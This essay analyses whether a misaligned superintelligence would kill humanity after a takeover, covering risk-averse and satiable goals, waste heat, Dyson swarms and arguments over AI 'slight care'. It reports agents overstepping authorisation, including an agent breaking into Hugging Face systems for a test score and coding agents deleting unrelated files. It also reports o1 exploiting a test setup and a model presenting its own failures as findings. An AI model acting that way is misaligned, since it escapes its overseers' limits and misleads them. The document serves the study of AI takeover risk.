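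A penalty for killing people would still protect the survivors of a catastrophe if it grew with every death, but it might not if it had a maximum. An AI that had killed billions of people could already have reached that maximum, and killing the rest would then not increase the penalty.

Deadlines are a neater way to deal with endless checking. If the AI has to make 1,000 paperclips by midnight, no recount after midnight can affect whether it succeeded. "As soon as possible" sets no such cutoff. Gallow's milk-delivering AI has no time for world domination before the delivery, but it might keep checking afterwards that the milk had really arrived. A yearly quota is safer than "as soon as possible", because seizing the planet to prevent a miscount could start a war, which would threaten next year's paperclips far more than the miscount would. That risk would be much smaller for an AI that had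 already won the war.

A limit on the region an AI takes over protects only people who live outside that region. *Can the AI be satisfied* points out that an AI content with one solar system may want ours. Even an AI that wanted a few other solar systems would begin its work on Earth, and could kill everyone by making the planet uninhabitable before it left.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes instead giving an AI what it wants when that is easy to do. It compares these easily satisfied preferences to hunger. Almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if that were the only way to eat, but people with enough food can be decent. This seems sensible for preferences that really are easy to satisfy, but it would not remove an open-ended goal that the same AI also had.

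### Risk-averse AI

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar or computer matters less to them than the one before. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over a half chance of $100. The authors recommend this formula for how much the AI values its wealth:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, and α sets how strongly it avoids risk. If α is 0.01, then $100 is worth about 0.63 to the AI, $1,000 is worth 0.99995, and the whole universe is worth 1.

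Suppose this AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that a promise to pay it for cooperating has a 51% chance of being kept. The rebellion is worth 0.5 to it. A promise of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), so it would prefer the promise once x passes about $394. With the same odds, an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would have to be promised 98% of the universe. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill made a similar suggestion about people in rich democracies, that they rarely rebel because they already have a lot to lose.

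The proposal is mainly meant to prevent a takeover. Thornley and MacAskill accept that it won't work on an AI that is nearly certain to win, because people could not offer it anything more certain. After a takeover, people may have nothing to offer, but the AI's attitude to risk would still affect how it treated them.

The formula has no stopping point, because its value approaches 1 without reaching it. But once the AI has $10,000, everything else in the universe adds only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to that value. Almost any disadvantage of killing people would outweigh that gain, so the AI would have very little reason to kill them for resources, though it could still have a reason to kill them for security. If the survivors had a one-in-a-billion chance of overthrowing the AI and leaving it with nothing, its expected loss would be a billionth of everything it valued, vastly more than the remaining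 resources are worth to it. A risk-averse AI would therefore be much less likely to kill everyone as a by-product of growth, but not clearly less likely to kill them as a precaution.

The paper also says that an AI that values each dollar less need not work less hard for it. The formula only describes choices between gambles, and the paper suggests training AIs to work equally hard whether they are rich or poor. This would make the AIs more useful, and it would also remove a dislike of effort, one of the things that might have made them stop.

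In one case, risk aversion could itself lead to extinction. An AI that cared only about human welfare and was very averse to risk might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something even worse. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine their proposal with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

Risk aversion has an advantage over satisficing because it gives an AI a reason to stay risk-averse. A satisficer has no objection to building a maximiser, whereas a risk-averse AI would object to building a successor that gambled with everything it had. Forethought argues that an agent following the formula satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice, so nobody could lead it through a series of trades that was certain to leave it worse off. The formula is also simple, which somewhat weakens the claim that only relentless optimisation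 has a simple structure.

It is less clear that training can produce such an AI. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports some success with fairly small models, whose risk aversion carried over to situations unlike those in training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured several frontier models' attitudes to risk. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's average payout to avoid the risk when the stakes were lowest, and about 15% when they reached $10 million. If the figure stayed at 15% at higher stakes, they would still value a half chance of the universe as highly as 42% of it for certain, so people would have to offer such an AI far too much to get it to forgo the gamble.

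### Not knowing where an AI would stop

Writers on this subject sometimes start by claiming that nobody can predict where a superintelligence would stop, and then conclude that it would not stop. The first claim is much easier to defend. People can predict that the chess engine Stockfish will beat a beginner, even though they can't predict its moves, because they know its goal is to win. If they don't know an AI's goals, they can't make the same kind of prediction about which outcome it will pursue.

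Not knowing how much power an AI would settle for doesn't give a probability that it would stop early, either. Suppose the amount could be anywhere between Yudkowsky's 1-kilowatt panel and the entire output of the Sun. If every watt in that range is equally likely to be the stopping point, the chance that the AI will settle for less than humanity uses today is about one in twenty trillion. If the stopping point is equally likely to fall within each tenfold increase in power, the chance is about 44%. Without knowing more about the AI, there is no reason to prefer one assumption over the other.

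Unpredictability is therefore a reason to be uncertain about extinction, and a good reason to be nervous. Near-certainty of extinction requires a further argument, such as Yudkowsky's claim that one of the AI's goals is likely to be open-ended, and so does confidence that the AI would stop in time.

### Whether current models overshoot or stop early

Yudkowsky's example of a driven AI was o1, an OpenAI model. During a security test in 2024, the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found a fault in the test setup and used it to get the answer. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models went much further and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a high score on a security test. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the security researcher Alan Woodward said the agent had not run amok,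 because it had done what it was asked and had basically cheated.

Both episodes are good evidence that AIs trained on hard problems can be very persistent. But in both, the AI had not yet reached its goal, so we can learn little from them about whether it would seek more afterwards.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this more directly. They put two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple simulated environments where they were supposed to keep something in balance, such as a renewable resource that they were meant to harvest without exhausting. The models often behaved sensibly for many steps, then drifted into pushing one quantity ever higher and ignoring the rest. They mostly succeeded when they had only one thing to keep in balance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models didn't simply lose track, because their failures systematically resembled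 those of runaway optimisers. But the models were small and are now old, and each trial lasted only 100 steps. The results suggest that an AI can understand a limit and still exceed it, but they don't establish that more capable models do the same.

Coding agents provide more recent evidence. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless tasks and recorded whether they also did things nobody had authorised, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never overstepped when its instructions spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it did so in 17.1% of cases without that statement. *SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of tasks across a range of agents and models, although the tasks were designed to provoke it. These agents exceeded their authorisation, but they did not accumulate resources without limit, and stating the boundaries plainly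 greatly reduced the overstepping in Claude Code.

An experiment with much simpler agents suggests that a limit on reward may not produce the behaviour its designers expect. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agents also had simulated needs, and could earn a total reward of at most 0.75 for relieving them. Solving the task earned more reward than that on every layout Metoyer checked. But when the agents could also press a button that reset their needs directly, only 2 of 80 training runs produced an agent that solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without the button. As in the paperclip example, the outcome depended on the size of the penalty. In one version of the experiment, every run succeeded with a penalty of 0.1 per press, but only 3 of 20 did with a penalty of 0.01.

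But Metoyer's agents did not become maximisers. Their behaviour stayed close to random, although both the task and the button were worth using. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues more generally that a model trained on an objective need not end up optimising it. This makes it harder to trust a finite goal as a safety measure, and equally hard to infer that a system trained to maximise a score will be a maximiser.

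Many current models have the opposite problem to the paperclip AI's obsessive checking and stop too early. In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, and in research tasks the models tended to rely on their first attempts. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its own experiment could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, a mistake that more checking would have helped it avoid.

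*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an agent assigned a whole research project wrote down a hypothesis, said it was ready for its next instruction and stopped after about 65 seconds. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that carry out physical tasks, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. When agents correctly reported success, they did so within about two steps of reaching the goal instead of continuing to check.

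Models often stop for reasons that have little to do with whether more work would be worthwhile. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied small models that search for information and found that these models rarely used their own judgement of the evidence to decide when to stop. Allowing one model to answer without evidence made it stop earlier, whatever it had found, and stating a budget made models stop at the deadline.

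Bostrom's argument is about an agent that compares the gain from each further step with its downsides. Current models often make that comparison badly, so their tendency to stop early is weak evidence that a superintelligence would stop early too. Companies are trying to make models better at judging when more effort is worthwhile. If they succeed, what the models count as a downside will matter more than it does now.

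## What the Earth and its people are worth as resources

An AI with an open-ended goal can always use more energy and matter. People's bodies contain some of both, and the AI could also use the land they live on and the sunlight that falls on it. This is one of Soares's two main reasons for thinking that a wholly indifferent AI would kill everyone. A demand for resources could kill people in three ways. The AI could use their bodies as raw material, take the land and energy they need to stay alive, or build factories and power stations that make the Earth uninhabitable as a by-product. The third could happen even if the AI wanted nothing that people had.

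Human bodies are worth very little as resources. Each contains roughly 500 megajoules of chemical energy, mostly in fat and protein, so burning all eight billion people would supply the world's current energy use for a little over two days. Sunlight delivers that much energy to the Earth in 23 seconds. People would also provide little building material, since they make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass.

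Other living things hold more energy, perhaps 20,000 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), or about thirty years of current energy use. An AI could easily find more elsewhere. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that the world's coal holds 578,000 exajoules and that the deuterium in the oceans, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use as fuel, holds 15.8 trillion. Christiano accepts that harvesting the biosphere might let an AI develop slightly faster, but he calls this a rounding error next to the damage from industry.

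Land is a more serious matter, because farms cover about a third of it and, like solar panels, need sunlight. Nachtrieb and Smith simulate a world in which AI's demand for energy grows by 15% a year and solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100. Their model leaves out farming, so it doesn't estimate how much food people would have. But an AI that wanted that much sunlight could get far more in space, so it would have a strong reason to take people's fields only while its industry was confined to the Earth.

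Christiano and Greenblatt both think the by-product is the most dangerous of the three. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%, and attributes 15 of those percentage points to industrial expansion. Christiano thinks a ruined climate is more important and more plausible than the better-known story in which an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and darkens the Earth. Their reasoning seems right, because almost any ambitious AI would want its industry to grow quickly, and very fast growth on the Earth's surface would kill people unless the AI took care to prevent it.

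### How industry would heat the Earth

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If industry releases extra heat, the Earth therefore warms until it radiates that heat away too, and its average temperature settles at roughly

T = 288 × (1 + H/A)^(1/4)

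Here 288 is today's average temperature in kelvin (about 15°C), H is the heat from industry and A is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, about 121,000 terawatts. People use about 20 terawatts, which warms the planet by a hundredth of a degree, far less than greenhouse gases do.

Industry run by AI might grow much faster than industry does now. According to *The industrial explosion*, an analysis of how AI could speed up physical production, fully automated robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. In Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a physicist also estimates roughly one doubling a year, even with heavy regulation. The table applies the formula to energy use that doubles repeatedly from today's level.

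| Doublings | Energy use compared with today | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 times | 0.8°C |
| 8 | 256 times | 3°C |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 11°C |
| 12 | 4,096 times | 40°C |
| 14 | 16,384 times | 112°C |

If the heat from industry doubled every year, it would be barely noticeable after six years and deadly almost everywhere after twelve. Warming of 11°C would make much of today's inhabited land dangerously hot, but some people could probably still live near the poles or in high mountains. After two more doublings, almost nowhere would be survivable. Industrial growth could therefore turn a partial catastrophe into extinction within a few years, without the AI making any new decision about people.

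The table is rough. The oceans would delay the warming by some years, while extra water vapour in the air would probably make it worse. The formula also applies only to energy that would not otherwise have heated the Earth, such as energy from fusion. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. Boiling away the oceans, which Greenblatt mentions as one way that industry might kill people, would take more than 600 years even if industry released as much heat as all the sunlight reaching the Earth and none of that heat escaped. People would die of heat or hunger long before then.

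Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C. Under steady growth, the time to any such limit is

t = k / r

where r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of how many times energy use has to multiply. They find that k is about 10, which means about 22,000 times today's energy use. Growth of 15% a year, which is how fast AI's power demand has grown recently, would get there in 67 years. Doubling every year would take about 14. The 67-year figure extends a short trend a very long way, and Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit if industry moved into space. But the physics is simple, and boiling is a generous limit. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), which models planets with ever-growing energy use, also considers the harm that rising temperatures would do to living things before liquid water disappeared.

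An AI would have its own reason to keep the Earth from getting that hot, because its machines need cooling. It might move its industry into space, and Nachtrieb and Smith report that companies are already planning to put data centres in orbit. But computers tolerate more heat than wheat does, so an AI that waited until its machines began to overheat might move too late to save people.

### How a swarm of collectors would affect the Earth

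An AI that outgrew the Earth might build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The Earth intercepts very little of the Sun's light. Its share is

(R / 2D)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

where R is the Earth's radius (6,370 km) and D is its distance from the Sun (150 million km). That is 4.5 parts in 10 billion, so a swarm could in theory collect practically everything and still leave people their daylight.

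The Earth's motion makes it harder to leave a gap in the collectors for sunlight to reach it. If the collectors orbit at Mercury's distance from the Sun, a gap that works all year has to be a ring around the Sun. If the Sun were a point of light, this ring would take up about 0.004% of the sphere on which the collectors orbit, nearly 100,000 times the share that the Earth needs at any one moment.

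But the Sun is more than a hundred times as wide as the Earth, and a collector would block some of the Earth's light whenever it passed in front of any part of the Sun's disc, as Mercury sometimes does. To keep the whole disc visible all year, the ring left open would have to take up about 0.7% of the sphere, roughly 16 million times the share that the Earth covers at any moment. Collectors on ordinary orbits couldn't stay out of this ring, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit.

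The AI wouldn't have to waste all that light. It could turn each collector edge-on for the short time it was between the Sun and the Earth, or put more collectors farther out to catch the light that missed the Earth. The figure of 4.5 parts in 10 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate if the AI does either of these, but much too low if it leaves a permanent gap.

The swarm's heat is a further problem. A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would leave the Earth with only the collectors' infrared glow, which plants can't live on. A swarm outside the Earth's orbit would let sunlight through but would warm the planet with its waste heat. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) found that only a swarm beyond the Earth's orbit could let life continue here while keeping the solar cells cool enough to work well. A complete swarm near the Earth's orbit would heat the planet by 140°C,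 according to *Kardashev's Curse*, Shaikh's short summary of Peters's work. Peters's more practical design, at about twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would collect 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3°C. An AI that wanted much more than 4% would probably also have to cool the Earth artificially.

### The billionaire and the $77

In a MIRI essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky disputes the argument that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He points out that Bernard Arnault has $170 billion and still won't give you $77.18. That sum is 4.54 ten-billionths of Arnault's fortune, and the Earth receives the same share of the Sun's output. An AI that left a gap in its swarm of solar collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth would have slightly less energy for everything else it wanted, and sparing the Earth would not be a reason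 for it to accept that loss.

The comparison refutes the claim that an AI would spare people just because doing so would take little of its resources, and Yudkowsky explicitly says that he intends it to do only that. Arnault could easily afford a $77 cookie, but he would buy it only if he wanted it. People could not count on random generosity either. If Arnault gave $77 to one random cause after another, his money would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more possible causes than that. One critic, commenting on another copy of the essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, conceded that superintelligences that didn't care about people would not spare them the sunlight.

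The Arnault comparison doesn't refute Christiano or Greenblatt, who also assume the AI has some slight reason to keep people alive. Arnault doesn't give $77 to every stranger, but he would probably spend it to avoid running over a dog. Yudkowsky would reply that an AI might not care about people even that much. That disagreement is about the AI's motives, not about how much sunlight it would lose.

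Yudkowsky also points out that an AI that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, about a 200,000th of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. This is a minimum, because it counts only the energy in people's food. If the AI grew the food under electric lamps and 1% of the electricity ended up in the food, it would need 80 terawatts, or about four times the world's current energy use. That would be hard for an AI that had just taken over to supply, but easy once its energy supply had doubled six or eight times.

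### What a delay would cost

For an AI that could leave the solar system, the Earth's sunlight would be a trivial loss. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that there are at least 10²¹ stars in the part of the universe that anyone starting from here could ever affect. If industry doubles every year, losing 4.5 parts in 10 billion of its power delays it by about a fiftieth of a second. Even the wasteful 0.7% ring would delay it by only about four days.

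By sparing people, such an AI would lose mainly time. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away, and the farthest are already out of reach even at the speed of light. Ord calculates that the reachable region shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, or about three galaxies out of 20 billion. The proportion is about the same for spacecraft travelling at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

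| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 2 days | about 1 in 900 billion |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 1 in 1 billion |

Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources by killing everyone. On Ord's figures, that range corresponds to delays from five years down to a little under two days. Christiano's own guess about the delay was closer to a month than a year, and he thought that people with MIRI's views should expect hours or days, because they expect AI to develop so fast. Greenblatt thinks that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its resources. A proportional loss from Arnault's $170 billion would be about $3 for a month's delay and $34 for a year's.

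Neither of them explains in detail where a month comes from, but a simple model gives a similar answer. Suppose that people take a fixed amount of output from an economy that is otherwise growing, and that this amount is a fraction c of total output at the start. As the economy grows, their share of it shrinks towards nothing. However long the growth continues, the total delay approaches

delay = −log₂(1 − c) × doubling time

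If output doubles every year, the delay is 27 days if people take 5% of the starting output, about six months if they take 30%, and a full year if they take half. Faster doublings shorten the delay in proportion. The model includes only the upkeep of people, not any limit on the heat the AI's industry may release.

The galaxy figures are approximate for other reasons too. A delay also wastes starlight. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so a one-year delay again wastes about one part in 5 billion of its remaining light. But Ord notes that starlight would be a tiny part of the available energy if a civilisation could turn a reasonable fraction of ordinary matter into energy by other means. His figures also assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as most cosmologists expect.

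Ord also argues that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft one part in 5 billion faster, or improved the chance of a successful launch by that much. An AI might therefore choose to spend years preparing, whether or not it cared about people. If those preparations didn't require wrecking the Earth, sparing people might cause no extra delay.

As with the resources needed to guard people, the loss being small matters only if the AI has some reason to spare them. An AI that placed no value on human survival would not wait, but one that valued it at a billionth of everything it could achieve would gain sixty times as much from a month's delay as it lost.

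### When the cost stops being small

The estimates so far assume a single AI that is in no hurry and can easily move its industry into space. If any of these assumptions is wrong, sparing people could take far more than a billionth of the available resources.

Competition between AIs makes the biggest difference. Christiano points out that going a couple of days faster hardly increases total resources but can greatly increase one competitor's share. Suppose that two equally large AI-run economies double every month and eventually divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one of them pauses for a month to protect people, it will be half as large as the other and end up with a third of the universe instead of half. That loss is ten billion times what a lone AI would lose by waiting a month. If the economies doubled only once a year, the one that paused would still lose about 1.4%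 of the universe. If the AIs were at war, the one that paused might be destroyed as a result.

Even if every AI involved had a slight wish to spare people, that wish would be too weak to save them in such a choice. Climate damage makes this worse, since one AI can't keep the Earth cool if its rivals are heating it. The Forethought interview covers a similar problem, that competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back growth for long.

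However, the AIs could all agree to slow down, and each would then keep its share. Such an agreement seems more feasible than many between rivals, because an industry large enough to overheat the planet would be easy to see from orbit. Greenblatt lists an industrial race as a danger only if the AIs can't coordinate. Capable AIs might be good at coordinating, but the danger could be greatest early on, when they didn't yet know how strong the others were and the first to expand might win everything.

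Impatience could also make a short delay matter to an AI. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that would lose more than one millionth of what it values by waiting a month. That takes a discount rate of only about 0.0012% a year. An AI that discounted the future by 10% a year, as some human investors do, would lose nearly 1% over the same month.

But an AI like that would have little interest in distant galaxies. Even at a discount rate of 0.0012% a year, it would value something a million years from now at less than a hundred-thousandth of the same thing today, and nearly all the reachable galaxies are much farther away than a million light-years. The AI would care mostly about what it could do near the Sun in the next few hundred thousand years, or in the next few decades if it was very impatient, so the Earth would be a much larger part of what it wanted. But Greenblatt notes that impatient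 AIs are less likely to take over in the first place. A takeover that needs years of preparation is worth less to them, and they are more likely to accept a deal that benefits them now.

Sparing people could also slow the AI's growth by limiting how much industry it can build on the Earth's surface. Suppose that people can tolerate industry that uses 64 times as much energy as today, which warms the planet by less than 1°C, but the AI would otherwise expand to 4,096 times today's energy use before moving into space. To spare people, it has to make the last six doublings in orbit. If industry grows as fast there as on the Earth, there is no delay. If doublings in orbit take twice as long, because the AI has to launch equipment or mine asteroids, the delay is six of the original doubling times.

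At one doubling a year, that would take six years, and the delay would lose the AI slightly more than a billionth of the reachable galaxies. At one doubling a month, it would take half a year. The estimate of a month therefore seems to assume either very fast doublings or an easy move into space. This is a minor weakness in Greenblatt's argument, since a patient AI would lose almost nothing by waiting even six years. The delay would matter enormously to an AI that was impatient or in a race.

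Greenblatt's last worry is that an AI might slightly prefer people to survive but fail to act on that preference. Human organisations often neglect small preferences. A company may prefer not to kill the newts on a building site, but it will kill them anyway if nobody has the job of moving them. He thinks an AI running an enormous industrial expansion might handle small priorities better than people do, and considers this failure plausible but unlikely. He puts the combined chance that impatience, a race or neglect would override a very small motive to spare people at around 20%, before allowing for AIs with stronger motives.

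### Saving the Earth, some people or copies of minds

An AI that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't have to keep the Earth as it is. Greenblatt considers three options. Preserving the whole planet would use the most resources, though he thinks it would still probably take less than a billionth of what the AI has. Keeping people in shelters while industry destroyed the biosphere would take less. Scanning people's brains and keeping only the copies might take a trillionth or even less, about as much as the AI would lose from a two-day delay.

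Shelters for everyone would be a big project at first. If each person needed ten tonnes of building material, eight billion people would need 80 billion tonnes, nearly three times the concrete the world now makes in a year. An economy sixty times as large could make that much in just over two weeks. The AI would have to build the shelters before the heat became deadly, but at one doubling a year it would have several years to do so.

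Shelters also have an advantage when AIs are competing with each other. No single AI can protect the climate from its rivals, but any one of them could keep some people in a cooled building or a space station without the others' agreement. Ten thousand people, which is probably enough to continue the species, need only one megawatt of food energy, or 100 megawatts if their food grows under inefficient lamps, about what one large data centre uses. An AI that cared only about preventing human extinction could therefore do so with few resources while almost everyone died, whereas one that cared about each living person would need room for billions.

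Keeping people alive as copies of their minds takes the fewest resources, because the copies need no farms, air or cooling for human bodies. But the AI would first have to develop the technology and scan people before they died, and it would then have to run the scans, since storing them doesn't keep anyone alive. People who agreed to become software would have survived by Greenblatt's definition, but by Sienicki and Sienicki's biological definition, humanity would be extinct even if every copy were running.

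## Whether a misaligned AI would care slightly about people

A patient AI without serious rivals would probably lose less than a billionth of its resources by keeping people alive, so a very weak reason to do so would be enough. The simplest such reason is that the AI might care slightly about people, preferring that they survive even if it wanted many other things more. A badly misaligned AI can still have this preference.

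In comments on two of Soares's posts, *But why would the AI kill us?* and *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano argues that a misaligned AI is fairly likely to care slightly about people. He claims that minds form their preferences messily. Evolution didn't give people one clean goal, and he doubts that training will give an AI one. He adds that people would be prominent in whatever the AI learned from, since they built it, dealt with it and looked like important actors in its world.

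Christiano then considers humans, the one kind of intelligent mind we can examine. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend far more than that on each of many things they barely value, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. He concludes that nobody can be confident that an AI would care about people less than this. He could accept an estimate of 50% for the chance that an AI would care slightly about people, but not one as low as 10%.

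A trillionth is a little too low a threshold, because an AI that delayed by a month would lose about 17 trillionths of the galaxies it could reach. But the same share of the world's yearly economic output would be only about $1,700, and people spend far more than that each year on pandas.

Messiness matters to the argument because an AI with many separate preferences is more likely to have at least one that favours human survival. Suppose an AI has 200 preferences, and each has an independent 1% chance of favouring human survival. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If all 200 grew out of a single goal, the chance might be only 1%.

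Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from an unusual history. In Christiano's summary of his view, people became kind because they had to trade favours, lived among allies, used empathy to understand one another and took up certain religions, among other things. On this view, aliens might have a 5% chance of ending up similarly kind, and AIs almost none. Christiano answers that if ten separate pressures pushed humans towards kindness, other minds probably face some pressures of their own. An AI, for example, learns by imitating people, and its developers reward it for treating people well.

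This argument is a good reason to reject a near-zero probability that a misaligned AI would care slightly about people, but it is weaker support for a probability of 50%. Rewarding an AI for kind behaviour could make it value kindness, but it could instead make it value approval, which it might get more easily from something other than people.

### Respect for people who already exist

An AI might also leave people alone without valuing humanity at all. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that AIs trained on human culture are likely to respect the boundaries of any being whose interests matter morally. Such an AI would leave humans alone because they were already there, but it wouldn't create them if there were none. It would treat a planet of octopus people the same way.

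The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly thinks, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, that a key part of niceness is responding directly to what others want. If some aliens don't want to die, a nice agent counts that as a reason not to kill them, even if it has no use for them. Christiano means this too when he says people care a little about actual cows getting what they want, not just about having nice-looking cows around.

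One reader objected that humans aren't as benevolent as Christiano thinks. This reader loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. That attitude protects living chickens but gives little assurance that the species will survive. An AI with the same attitude towards people wouldn't care whether humanity continued, but it might still let people have children because many of them want to.

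But respecting every existing being could take a lot of resources. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research pointed out that an AI might care about whales and chimpanzees as much as people, and protecting them all would mean preserving whole ecosystems. Greenblatt accepted the point, though he thinks it would be more natural for an AI to care most about people.

### Why Soares thinks slight care is hard to produce

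Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly about people would be nearly as difficult as solving alignment as a whole, if the care has to last once the AI is as capable as it can be and has had time to reflect. An AI that capable can get exactly what it wants, so it doesn't have to settle for the people who happen to exist. An AI that has reflected has examined its values and resolved the conflicts between them. A preference that makes a chatbot pleasant today may not survive either change.

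His main example is substitution. People who want to preserve nature might remove the suffering of wild animals and adjust the rest to their taste if they could. If an AI treated people the same way, it would replace them with an imitation of humanity.

Suppose training left a superintelligent AI with a liking for satisfied users. It could build small artificial minds that were delighted by every answer and needed a thousandth of the energy a person does. That liking would then give it no reason to feed human users. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes compared this to satisfying the wish for a pet with a plush toy.

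*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same reasoning to curiosity. An AI that enjoyed studying minds could probably build more interesting ones than ours, and one that valued its own history might keep a digital record of people instead of keeping them alive.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, the website's fullest reply to Christiano's kind of argument, argues that giving an AI some human values is not like giving it all of them at a low weight. The AI's other preferences would distort each small one, so an AI that wanted to preserve people would probably want to edit them first. Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or it might count all animals as people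 and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

Christiano replies that if ordinarily kind people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated the help, the people would try something else or leave them alone. He thinks it is misleading to say that only a rare and precise form of caring avoids outcomes as bad as murder.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Yudkowsky and Soares ask how likely people are to flourish, and several of their bad endings, such as a permanent dictatorship or a world stuck with the moral values of the 2020s, leave people alive. Many more kinds of care would prevent extinction than would produce a good future. Soares shifted slightly during the exchange, writing that it had made him take more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep the people already alive and warp them, though he was unsure how far above 1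 in 1,000 to put the chance.

Substitution is a strong objection to relying on an AI that values *something like humans*, because there could always be better examples of that type than the people who exist now. The objection is weaker if the AI respects existing people, just as a mother who wants her daughter to live will not accept a cleverer and more cheerful girl instead.

It is less clear whether such respect would survive reflection. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expects that after enough thought he wouldn't favor the beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over others who could exist. Another commenter answered that an AI with some kindness wouldn't change itself if it could predict that the result would horrify it. Habryka replied that the result might horrify only us. This seems right, since each change could look like an improvement to the AI. So reflection could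 destroy the AI's respect for people, but this argument doesn't show that it would.

### A fixed share or a fixed amount

Even an AI whose care survived reflection might not act on it. The longest dispute under Greenblatt's notes is about what caring slightly means. The AI might be willing to spend a tiny fixed share of whatever it has, or it might value human survival at a tiny fixed amount. If the AI is very rich, the share could be much larger than the fixed amount.

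Suppose the AI can reach a billion galaxies and would lose one of them by sparing people. If it values human survival at a thousandth of a galaxy, it would give up a thousand times what it gains by sparing them. If it is instead willing to give up a billionth of its galaxies for them, that is just enough to spare them. The table is based on the assumption that sparing people always takes a billionth of the galaxies within reach.

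| Galaxies within reach | Lost by sparing people | Values survival at 0.001 galaxy | Will spend a billionth of its budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | Spares them | Spares them |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | Spares them | Spares them |
| 1 billion | 1 | Kills them | Spares them |
| 20 billion | 20 | Kills them | Spares them |

The AI in the third column becomes more dangerous as it gets richer, although its feelings about people don't change. Our galaxy has about a hundred billion stars, so in valuing humanity at a thousandth of a galaxy, this AI values it as highly as a hundred million stars. Even so, on Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies drift out of reach, it would wait no more than about three hours to save everyone.

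Two simple formulas produce the two kinds of behaviour:

fixed amount: value = G + 0.001 × H

fixed share: value = ln G + 10⁻⁹ × H

G is the number of galaxies the AI gets, and H is 1 if people survive and 0 if they don't. In the second formula, losing a billionth of the galaxies lowers ln G by about 10⁻⁹ no matter how many the AI gets, so it will always give up that share to keep people alive.

The commenter who began the dispute thought the fixed amount was the natural reading. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI would spend a small share on people only if it had another feature, such as a taste for variety or less interest in each additional galaxy.

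Greenblatt denied that he was assuming either. By slight care he means a willingness to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of all resources, and he would call the apples case a slight preference. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would kill everyone, for the same reason that it would kill aliens. But people often have other kinds of motives, and he thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

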